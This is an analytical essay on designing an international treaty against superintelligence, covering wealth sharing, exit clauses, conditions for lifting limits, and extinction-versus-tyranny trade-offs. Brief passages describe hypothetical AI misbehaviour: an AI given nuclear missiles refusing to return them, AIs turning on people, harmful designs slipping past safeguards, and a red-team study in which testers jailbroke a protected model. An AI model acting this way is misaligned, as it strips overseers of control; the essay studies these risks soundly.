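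Plan A tries to limit the concentration of wealth by making companies buy permits. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, quotes its figures that in 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and each permit will cost about $200,000. If companies had to buy one for every robot, they would pay $16 trillion, or roughly $47,000 for each American. The permits are valuable because they are scarce, and the government decides who gets that value. When the European Union launched its carbon market in 2005, it gave most permits to companies for free. Power companies raised their prices as if they had paid for the permits and kept the difference. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring governments to auction permits and licences, and to make them expire after a few years so that newcomers can bid.

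### Instruments for sharing the gains

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) describe a version of the Windfall Clause in which an AI company commits to donate all its profits above a very high level, for example 1% of world output. That threshold is now about $1.2 trillion, roughly nine times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so no company would owe anything yet. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that people are more likely to accept redistribution, and to honour it, if they commit to it before the gains arrive.

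I think they are right that companies would accept the clause, but probably too hopeful that companies would honour it. A company that earns more than $1.2 trillion a year can afford very good lawyers to contest the clause, and it may be able to move the profits to a subsidiary that never signed. If the clause takes everything above the threshold, the company has no reason to earn more. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who made the original proposal in 2020, consider a share that rises with profits instead. A treaty could make the promise binding by having every member write it into law.

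A gift of shares now would be harder to undo than a promise to share future profits. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". At the company's valuation of about $1.8 trillion, that stake is worth about $90 billion, or $11 per person worldwide. Its value would grow with the company's, and nobody would have to agree on a definition of profit. But Anthropic doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so for now the fund could only raise money from its stake by selling shares or borrowing against them.

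*The Missing Institution* (Yelizarova) argues for a global dividend system that would share AI wealth if AI breaks the link between work and income. A 1% levy on AI companies' current revenue of $131 billion would raise $1.31 billion a year, or about 16 cents for each of the world's eight billion people. If AI companies one day had revenue of $10 trillion and paid 10% of it, the fund would receive $1 trillion a year, or $125 per person. That is a substantial part of a year's income for people in the poorest countries, though few Americans would notice it. The total would be about five times what rich countries now spend on foreign aid.

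The choice of what to tax also matters. A levy on revenue is easy to calculate, but companies can pass it on to customers in poor countries, and it misses companies that use their AI only internally, for instance to trade shares. A levy on profits would have raised nothing from Anthropic in the first half of 2026. An annual charge on each chip could use the counts that treaty inspectors will already be making, but it would give ordinary companies a financial reason to hide chips. Charging the manufacturer once, when a chip leaves the factory, would avoid this. The United States would probably resist any of these taxes. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax for multinationals in 2021, but four years later the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions.

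A treaty could also guarantee poorer countries some computing capacity and access to models. If it reserved 1% of the world's current capacity for Africa, the continent would have one H100-equivalent for about every 9,000 people, while the United States has one for every 28. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that only 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with up to 91% of Europeans, so many people couldn't use the chips without better connections. Access would help a clinic that lacks specialists, but it wouldn't replace lost export income. The Philippines, for example, earns close to $40 billion a year from call centres and other outsourced office work. If foreign clients automated that work, giving every Filipino a free model would not bring the income back.

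Plan A's citizen's dividend is far larger than any of these. According to *Introducing Plan A*, it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The plan funds the dividend by selling permits and ties it to the production of computing power. Paying it to 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion in 2033, more than a quarter of today's American GDP, and $544 trillion in 2035, several times today's world GDP. The dividend is therefore affordable only if the plan's forecast of extraordinary growth is right, and that growth would not happen under MIRI's halt.

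Plan A also restricts AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties can monitor, mainly to limit shifts in power between countries. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. A shared growth limit prevents that, but someone has to decide how many robots each country may have. According to the review that quotes the permit prices, this decision will probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

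The scenario is vaguer about other countries. They would get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of future wealth, though Scott Alexander gives no figure for that share. Hosting a data centre brings some tax revenue and a few jobs, while most of the profit goes to the owner. A dividend also depends on the politicians who control it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap. Alaskans could vote against him, but a Kenyan who relied on a dividend from American robots would have no vote in the country that paid it.

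### Two earlier bargains

Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to share equipment and knowledge. The results have been modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks members for around €100 million a year for its technical cooperation fund, which supports work in medicine, farming and water in about 150 countries. Only about thirty countries have nuclear power. Two of these, India and Pakistan, never joined the treaty, and South Africa is the only African country with a working nuclear power station.

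Sharing civilian nuclear technology also spread the means to make weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A 2009 study by Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Exporters tightened their rules after India's test, which treaty members without nuclear industries saw as a breach of the bargain. In 2008 the exporters exempted India from a central rule, so it regained the benefits without joining the treaty. AI chips raise the same problem, and money and access to finished models are safer to share, because a cluster that a country receives for its hospitals can also train models.

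The Montreal Protocol's fund worked much better. In 1987 China and India refused to sign, because they expected to need hundreds of millions of refrigerators and the substitutes for ozone-depleting gases cost more. In 1990 the richer members agreed to pay the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every country did. Poorer countries also got ten more years to comply, and they hold half the seats on the fund's committee. Rich countries have put in about $5 billion since 1991, or some $140 million a year. Even so, after 2012 factories in eastern China secretly made large amounts of a banned gas, until scientists detected it in the air and the government closed them down.

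The Montreal fund was cheap because it paid for specific things, such as converting a factory, and because substitutes existed. Countries couldn't itemize the cost of giving up superintelligence in the same way. Still, the 16-cent levy looks better by comparison, because a fund with $1.3 billion a year would have about nine times the Montreal fund's average budget. It would be too small to be a useful world dividend, but it could pay for inspectors, DNA screening and computer security in countries that can't afford them.

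### Should a safety treaty deal with distribution?

People who want a narrow treaty worry that a broad one would take too long to negotiate. Every government has views on taxes, trade and development, and adding these subjects would give some governments a reason to hold up the rest of the treaty. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, a treaty delayed for a decade by talks about a global dividend could come too late. To avoid this delay, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention that states the common aims, including fair sharing of the benefits, and separate protocols that fill in the details. They would negotiate the safety protocol first, with a small group of countries if necessary.

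The ozone treaties followed a similar order. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits, the Montreal Protocol added them two years later, and the fund came three years after that. Without the fund, China and India might have stayed out. A promise to discuss benefits later is also worth less to a poor country once it has signed, because it has given up its main leverage.

The opposing view is that states won't join a treaty, or stay in it, unless they get a share. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would negotiate safety first, but they still think that benefiting all of humanity is probably a moral and political imperative, because the worst risks affect everyone equally. In Plan A, countries other than the United States and China agree to follow the rules in exchange for their share. But Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with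 AI.

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this underestimates the other countries. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip industry, and they would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and their industries' profits. I think he is right about these countries, because the treaty needs their factories. Most others have much less leverage, although any of them could host a covert project.

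Friedman mainly argues that the United States and China may both fear a catastrophe and still disagree about who should be ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which the United States is especially likely to refuse. If a deal preserved the American lead instead, China would see it as containment. Friedman concludes that verification can't make a deal work if one side rejects how it divides the gains.

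Suppose, for example, that a treaty would be worth 100 to the two countries together. Each accepts only if it gets at least what it expects without a treaty, plus enough to offset the risk that the other cheats.

| Case | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Sum | Can they divide 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verification | 60 + 10 | 25 + 10 | 105 | No |
| Strong verification | 60 | 25 | 85 | Yes |
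| Strong verification, and the US is confident of winning the race | 80 | 25 | 105 | No |

In the first case the only obstacle is fear of cheating, so better verification makes a deal possible, and Friedman's conclusion is too general. He is right about the third case, where better benefit sharing wouldn't help either, because no division of 100 satisfies both sides. A deal becomes possible only if at least one side's expectations change, for example if Washington decides that it probably couldn't control what it would win. Plan A expects such a change as the danger becomes obvious. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that the Communist Party controls.

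The numbers also rest on the assumption that the gains can be divided like money, which isn't quite true of a technological lead. If each government mainly wants to be stronger than the other, it will count the other's gains as its own losses. This is a reason to reward cooperation with things that add little to military strength, such as permit income or medicines developed with AI's help. Friedman would start with narrow obligations and concessions that either side can take back, such as easing export controls on certain conditions. That wouldn't settle who leads, but each government could see how the other uses a small concession before making a large one.

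A safety treaty doesn't need a world dividend to get started, and at 16 cents a person there is little to distribute yet. But it does need to deal with the transfers of wealth it causes. If its limits make chips and licences scarce, the text should require members to auction them and pay part of the proceeds into a fund that covers poorer members' costs. Negotiators need to settle this at the start, because companies that receive free licences will lobby to keep them and can use the profits from those licences to do it. The treaty can do much less about how wealth is divided between owners and workers within each country, since national governments decide how to tax profits and whether to pay a dividend. A draft could therefore meet the condition on wealth between countries without meeting it inside most of them.

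## Changing or ending the treaty

Nobody will get the compute cap, the licences and the voting rules right at the first attempt, so a treaty needs a way to change them, as well as rules for members that want to leave. If leaving is easy, the treaty doesn't reliably prevent superintelligence. If the United States and China each had a 2% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both would still be members after thirty years would be only about 30%. If leaving is nearly impossible, a cap guessed in 2025 could still bind people in 2080, even if researchers had long since learned to build advanced AI safely.

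Most proposals concentrate on the limits and say little about when to lift them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from ETH Zurich, addresses that question. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that loosens the limits once it is met, and imagines a cap on training compute that rises in steps. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, that a few weaker AI states have not, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

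Earlier treaties offer little to copy for ending an AI treaty once it has achieved its goals. One review of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer found none that specifies the achievements that would end it. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave.

### Finke's four criteria

Finke judges a condition for relaxing the treaty's limits by its accuracy, its verifiability, how much sovereignty it preserves, and its precedents. An accurate condition is met only when the dangers have receded, even though companies will try to satisfy it on paper and others may want to keep the limits for their own reasons. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. Sovereignty matters because states want a plausible way out in case they change their minds, and Finke expects a state without one to be more likely to cheat.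 Precedents matter because governments trust mechanisms that have worked before.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict. For example, anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI is safe. The table gives his ratings of seven types of condition.

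| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the limits stay unless all parties agree to end them) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Expiry on a set date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member's right to leave in exceptional circumstances | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
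| One global project that develops AI for everyone | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness here means both safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. A global project would replace the competing companies, so its managers could slow down without a rival overtaking them. But if the condition for lifting the limits required a particular state to take part, that state could keep them in force by staying out.

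The ratings for incidents seem too high. As Finke points out, AI under the treaty would be weaker than the AI that came after it, so ten years with few or no incidents would be poor evidence of how safe the later AI would be. Incidents are also easy to manipulate. One database listed 370 of them in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and a government that wanted them lifted could stop reporting incidents.

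Only progress in preparedness is rated high for accuracy, and nobody has yet written a good test of it. Finke therefore recommends the type in the last row of the table, although it is the only one he can't rate on the criterion he considers most important.

### What happens if the parties never agree

Under Finke's proposal, the treaty runs for five years. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the treaty's limits, and the parties decide whether to accept them. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties can't agree within five years, they may extend the treaty by another two or end it. A member can leave earlier, on four months' notice, if it cites extraordinary events. Finke models the treaty on the 1985 ozone convention, which committed states to research and left the limits for later. His treaty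 instead applies limits at once and has the parties settle later how to lift them, because AI moves much faster than ozone loss.

The weak point is that the cap disappears if the parties agree on nothing, because even an extension needs their agreement. A government that wants to resume the race only has to reject every proposal for five years. Finke requires the parties to consent to the conditions so that the new body can't impose ones that are too lax or too strict. But NATO and China together make 33 governments, and if each had an independent 95% chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only 18% of the time. Allies often decide together, so the real chance is higher, and Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset could be enough. That subset would surely include the United States and China, and either could still let the treaty lapse by withholding consent.

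The treaty's end would also be abrupt. If MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP vanished overnight, a company with large data centres could train at 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit. That single training run would bring more than two and a half years of progress at the pre-treaty pace of growth in compute and algorithms. Finke wants the cap to rise gradually, but that will happen only if the parties agree on the steps.

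The Non-Proliferation Treaty guarded against a sudden end. After 25 years, its members had to extend it, either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they chose to extend it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons gave up the threat of non-renewal, their best means of pressing the five nuclear powers to disarm.

An AI treaty could renew itself for two years whenever the parties fail to agree on anything else. A stalemate would then keep the treaty's limits in place without making them permanent, since their defenders would have to justify them again every two years. This would still favour whoever likes the limits as they are. That seems better than favouring their opponents if the main danger is extinction, but worse if it is a cartel of two governments.

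### MIRI's open-ended halt and Plan A's target date

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might lift the limits once alignment research has a track record of solving its problems over several years and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Their suggested conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously. Leaders could add others, for instance on unemployment or concentration of power.

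These conditions appear in the commentary, not in the articles on duration and revision. The review conferences that MIRI plans every three years couldn't add them, because only the United States and China can amend the treaty. Either country could therefore keep the limits in place after the world had met every condition, and together they could lift the limits before it had met any.

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders can always shorten a halt that proves longer than necessary. They also foresee that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the treaty against the risk of scrapping it and building superintelligence themselves. If leaders scrapped it then, they would be lifting the limits because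 enforcement was failing, whatever the state of alignment research.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a prohibition until there is a "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Neither Finke's types nor MIRI's suggested conditions include public consent. It would be easy to measure by referendum in countries with free elections, but nearly impossible to measure in China.

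Plan A has a target date of around 2040. *Introducing Plan A* describes a step between the plan's pause at expert level and superintelligence. Once humans are very certain that the expert-level AIs are aligned, they give those AIs the final say over things like nuclear missiles, while human leaders continue to make everyday policy. The plan treats the date as flexible after that. Scott Alexander would give the AIs until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure about superintelligence.

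Rodriguez and Cox say that everything stays reversible during the plan's decade of caution. Transferring the missiles to an AI would end that, because the AI could refuse to give them back.

Under Plan A, China and America would also lose data centres if the deal collapsed. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario, in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal dissolved, American and Canadian forces would move to seize China's data centres, and China would destroy its chips rather than let them be captured. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, thinks that building so many data centres is a good idea only if this threat is reliable.

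A treaty can also change for the worse without ending. One of Plan A's writers at the AI Futures Project accepted in an online exchange that the United States and China might begin with the plan and later switch to a more authoritarian version, for example by dropping the privacy rules. None of the three proposals gives citizens a way to stop such an amendment.

### Who decides that AI is safe

Finke considers giving the decision to a council of safety experts. The parties could ask it a broad question, such as how likely unrestricted AI would be to cause human extinction over the next 25 years. The answer would rest on many guesses, and a government that disagreed would feel ruled by a committee. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific problems. One candidate is proving mathematically that a system can't produce harmful output, which many developers think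 is out of reach. Another is giving a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers.

A third candidate is a test in which people attack the model. Finke describes a study by Sharma and colleagues (2025) in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers in ten test cases. They often succeeded in some cases, but nobody succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat every test case within five days.

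Even if testers attack a model for 3,000 hours without success, we can be 95% confident only that people like them would succeed less than once per 1,000 hours on average. If attackers spent 100,000 hours a day on the released model (an invented figure), that test result would be consistent with up to a hundred successes a day.

Companies could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the verdict. They could train their models specifically to pass the test, fund council members' research, or offer the members jobs afterwards. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the plan's biggest worry as a harmful AI design that gets past all the safeguards. The risk is greater because AIs would do much of the alignment research, so people would partly depend on the AIs for evidence that the AIs are safe.

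Rulers could corrupt the judgement in either direction. A president who expected to win a race could appoint optimists. One who controlled the licences, or held the best model from before the treaty, could appoint people who always want another year of research, which would sound responsible. MIRI's consensus rule makes delay easier than premature change, since either superpower can block a change. Finke's default makes premature change easier.

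Some precautions would help against both. The council could choose its tests before anyone knows which companies would pass, and keep part of them secret until testing day. Separate teams in the two countries could repeat the tests and receive a reward for every failure they find. The cap could rise tenfold at a time, and fall back after a year unless both governments confirmed the increase. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let a single party bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany did so in 2025, although Russia and China rejected the result. Lowering the cap again wouldn't undo training that had already taken place, so models from the trial year would have to stay in monitored data centres until the governments confirmed the increase.

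### How states have left treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons. It bound its members until at least the end of 1936, and any of them could end it then by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, when its navy was already designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the permitted size. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, so the other powers had seven years after the notice before they faced the ship.

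In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. The treaty allowed a country to leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and President George W. Bush cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. The United States could judge for itself whether events met this test. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia renounced another arms treaty, START II, the next day, and builders started work on an interceptor site in Alaska within days.

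North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision one day before its three months' notice ran out. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. In 2006 North Korea tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor it had run while it was a member.

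Scher and colleagues try to prevent this from happening again. Their draft requires a departing state to first hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It still allows other states to use force against that state after it leaves if it works towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions didn't stop North Korea.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without either country withdrawing. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections had already stopped by then because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Finke's treaty could expire in the same way after seven years.

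If drafters leave out an exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) governs withdrawal. For countries that haven't ratified the convention, such as the United States, the customary law that it largely reflects applies instead. Article 54 lets a party leave at any time if all the others consent. Without that consent, Article 56 allows a party to withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the party must give twelve months' notice.

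Article 62 also lets a party leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. But a court would probably reject that argument, because anyone drafting an AI treaty today foresees that possibility.

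Omitting a withdrawal clause may achieve little. In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN replied that withdrawal required the consent of every other party. North Korea is still a party, but this has not helped its citizens.

### A state gives notice

Suppose a member gives notice on 1 January because it wants to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. A one-gigawatt data centre can run about 700,000 H100s, which would finish the training in 16 days. Finke, citing Epoch AI's data, reports that the fastest planned construction of a centre this size is 12 months, and that the fastest completion of any frontier data centre so far took about four months. The table shows how long the other members have before the training is finished, if the departing state obeys the rules until its notice expires.

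| Position of the departing state | Four months' notice (Finke) | Twelve months' notice (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the data centre and keeps its chips | 4.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Owns the chips and builds in 4 months | 4.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Owns the chips and builds in 12 months | 12.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Has to give up its chips before it leaves | Not part of the proposal | Years, perhaps more than ten |

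The United States and China are in the first row, so the time it takes to build a data centre would not delay them. Their breakout time is the notice period plus a few weeks of training. It could be shorter under Plan A, because a departing state would already have expert-level AIs. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's default forecast of only two months between such AIs and superintelligence, and Plan A relies on destroying data centres for this reason.

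The option in the last row gives far more warning, but it requires a superpower to surrender its chips just when it has decided it needs them. Scher and colleagues would back this requirement with the threat of force, which is hardly credible against the United States or China. Locks that stop the chips from working once other governments refuse to renew the licences would work better, provided the parties had installed them years earlier.

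Finke chose a four-month notice period so that members could respond in time to an outsider that has acquired enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and has begun to build. If construction takes four months, a member that gives notice as soon as it starts can leave the treaty and begin training on the same day as the outsider. With a 12-month notice period, it would have to wait another eight months. Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, so a wait that long could put a leading country behind, and few governments would accept it.

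MIRI replies that the members should stop the outsider instead of racing it. If they can, a short notice period needlessly weakens the treaty, and Finke agrees, saying he wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause at all if no outsider could build frontier AI. If they can't, a long notice period will probably fail the first time a member needs to withdraw. Even four months is short by normal standards, since nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in one study had longer notice periods.

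His scenario also assumes a cap so high that training at the limit takes a data centre as large as those American companies now use for their largest models. At MIRI's cap, 116 H100s would be enough, which almost any country could buy. A member that wanted to leave could then cite an outsider's progress in the treaty's first year.

### If some AI should never exist

All of these proposals treat the ban as a delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A holds that people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it forever. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its view that even a well-run complete halt would plausibly collapse within about ten years. Plan A says the best version of a halt would be presented as temporary from the start and include a plan for when development resumes.

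Others hold that people should never build AI above a certain level. Finke names Anthony Aguirre, who argued in 2023 against building superintelligence. On this view, a condition for relaxing the ban is a defect, because it gives companies a target to work towards and makes the ban seem provisional. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such condition. Its duration is unlimited, and no member has ever withdrawn. But hardly anyone expects great benefits from biological weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would leave some people thinking, year after year, about the cures it might have found.

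A permanent treaty also needs a lower yearly risk of failure than a temporary one. A treaty with a 95% chance of lasting thirty years has an 84% chance of lasting a century at the same yearly risk. To have a 95% chance of lasting a century, its yearly risk would have to stay near 0.05%. No text can make a ban permanent, because Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to end a treaty at any time if they all agree.

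Guerreschi's condition that a treaty must reliably prevent superintelligence leaves the duration unspecified. If prevention must be permanent, Plan A fails the condition by design, and so does any draft that lists the circumstances in which superintelligence may go ahead. If prevention need only last until people can build superintelligence safely, a permanent ban is stricter than the condition requires, and its supporters have to defend the extra restriction on other grounds.

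A treaty could set different terms for ending its compute cap and its bans on dangerous abilities. The cap is a crude proxy for danger, and there is little reason to keep it once better measures exist. A ban on AI systems that can copy themselves across the internet without human help, for example, could stay in force indefinitely. Finke thinks such bans might not need conditions for relaxing them, because they would describe the danger directly. But they would need tests that companies can't cheat, and nobody has those yet, so for now the treaty would have to rely on the cap.

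## Weighing catastrophe against permanent tyranny

A treaty can make extinction less likely but tyranny more likely, because someone must hold the power to enforce it. To compare these effects, we can assign a value of 1 to a good future, 0 to human extinction, and *v* to a permanent worldwide tyranny. *v* is negative for anyone who thinks such a tyranny would be worse than extinction.

Write p_c and p_t for the chances of extinction and tyranny without a treaty, and q_c and q_t for the same chances with one. The expected score is 1 − p_c − (1 − v)p_t without the treaty and 1 − q_c − (1 − v)q_t with it. Ignoring any cost of delay, the treaty is better when

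p_c − q_c > (1 − v)(q_t − p_t).

The left side is the extinction risk that the treaty removes. The right side is the tyranny risk it adds, multiplied by the difference in value between a good future and a tyranny. Suppose a treaty cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%. If *v* is 0, meaning that tyranny is as bad as extinction, the treaty can add up to 8 percentage points of tyranny risk and still be worth having. That limit falls to 4 points if *v* is −1 and rises to 16 if *v* is 0.5.

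The right side can also be negative. The scenario "AI 2027" ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and in *Introducing Plan A* Scott Alexander calls "oligarchy or extinction" the likely result of an uncontrolled race. If the race is more likely than the treaty to produce a tyranny, the treaty reduces both risks and is the better choice however bad tyranny is. Much of the disagreement over treaties is therefore about p_t, the risk of tyranny without a treaty.

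### The coin-flip

Guerreschi finds it understandable that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence at even odds than accept a treaty that turns into an authoritarian dystopia. If the gamble leads to either a good future (scored 1) or extinction (scored 0), its expected score is 0.5, so certain tyranny is worse only if its score, *v*, is below 0.5. Many people would score it that low. Even a mild oligarchy in which most people lived decently might score 0.1 compared with a future without disease or poverty.

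But no treaty makes tyranny certain. A treaty that completely prevented extinction would be better than the coin-flip as long as its chance of ending in tyranny stayed below 0.5/(1 − *v*). That is 50% if *v* is 0, 25% if *v* is −1 and 10% if *v* is −4. The coin-flip also overstates the value of the gamble, because survivors might be ruled by whoever controls the superintelligence. If half of the surviving futures were tyrannies, even a treaty certain to end in tyranny would be worse than the gamble only if *v* were below a third.

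Guerreschi's remark includes a second fear, that a treaty could shut humans and other sentient beings out of an astounding future. A free world that never builds superintelligence should therefore be scored separately. Someone who gives it 0.1 thinks a permanent ban loses 90% as much as extinction, so the 8 points in the example have to cover the risk of a permanent ban as well as the risk of tyranny. Someone who thinks a million more years of ordinary human life would be nearly as good as that future has little reason to worry about a permanent ban.

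### How likely is extinction?

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, asking for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%. It rose to 10% when the question mentioned people's inability to control AI, so the wording alone could double the estimate. The question combines extinction with futures in which humanity survives but is disempowered, and this calculation has to keep the two separate.

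In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with good records of predicting political and economic events, gave 0.38%. The two groups argued for months but hardly changed each other's minds. The superforecasters also gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had underestimated how fast AI would progress, but that doesn't prove them wrong about what advanced AI would do.

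Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is far more worried. In the interview Rodriguez and Cox published, he says AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions.

The table shows how much tyranny risk a treaty could add if it removed four-fifths of the extinction risk in each case.

| Extinction risk without a treaty | Points allowed if *v* = 0.5 | If *v* = 0 | If *v* = −1 |
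|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 3% (AI specialists) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5% (researchers' median, including disempowerment) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% (even odds) | 80 | 40 | 20 |

The allowance varies more than a hundredfold from top to bottom but only fourfold from left to right. So it depends far more on whom we believe about extinction than on whether tyranny is half or twice as bad as extinction.

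Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, and the people who give them are not a random sample. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, shows how much the choice of sample can matter. Respondents estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answer was 90% among people from a conference on human-level AI, but 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. People who expect AI to be momentous tend to go to conferences about it, those who expect it to be deadly tend to take jobs in AI safety, and those who build it for a living have a motive to play down the danger.

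The calculation also requires q_c, the risk that remains with a treaty, which hardly anyone has estimated. Kokotajlo cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. If that figure and his "more likely than not" refer to the same outcome, the plan would remove at least 35 points of risk and would still be worthwhile if it added 17 points of tyranny risk, even at *v* = −1. But they may refer to different outcomes, since AIs could turn on people without killing them all, and a total catastrophe could be something other than extinction. He and his co-authors put the chance that anything like the plan happens at only 5 to 20%.

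Extinction deserves much more weight than tyranny only if tyrannies eventually end. Some people hold that extinction outweighs everything else because it cancels every future generation. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. But he counts any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and a tyranny that lasted as long as humanity would waste that potential too. His argument therefore supports a *v* close to 0 for a permanent tyranny.

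### Why past tyrannies ended, and why an AI-backed one might not

Totalitarian regimes have so far ended. *Stable totalitarianism* estimates that they killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of their fall. The economist Bryan Caplan examined whether their fall was luck in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and concluded that they could have lasted much longer.

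Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions starved. Their systems softened because the next leaders, Khrushchev and Deng, didn't want to keep sacrificing lives and wealth on the same scale. Caplan thinks this was mainly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this by closing its borders, but then it learned nothing from abroad and fell behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and no richer neighbours, so it could stagnate without endangering its rule. Orwell's *1984* describes a variant with three totalitarian states, none of which makes the others look bad.

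Succession is a strong check on tyranny if it happens many times. Suppose each leader rules for 15 years and has a 10% chance of being a reformer. The regime then has less than one chance in a thousand of lasting a thousand years.

Caplan doubted that better surveillance would prolong totalitarian regimes, because terror already kept the public quiet. He thought the danger to a regime came from secret doubters inside the party, and he worried about brain scans or genetic tests that could find them. He also worried about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

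AI could remove the need for successors. "AGI and Lock-In" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how, using AGI to mean AI that can do all the work people do. A ruler could write his goals into AI officials, who don't age, lose faith or retire. The remaining danger is that the goals change by accident, which ordinary error correction deals with. The ruler could keep several copies, compare them every year, and restore any that differed from the majority. If each copy had a 1% chance of corruption a year, and nothing corrupted many of them together, five copies would lose the original goals about once in 100,000 years, and fifteen copies about once in 1.5 trillion years.

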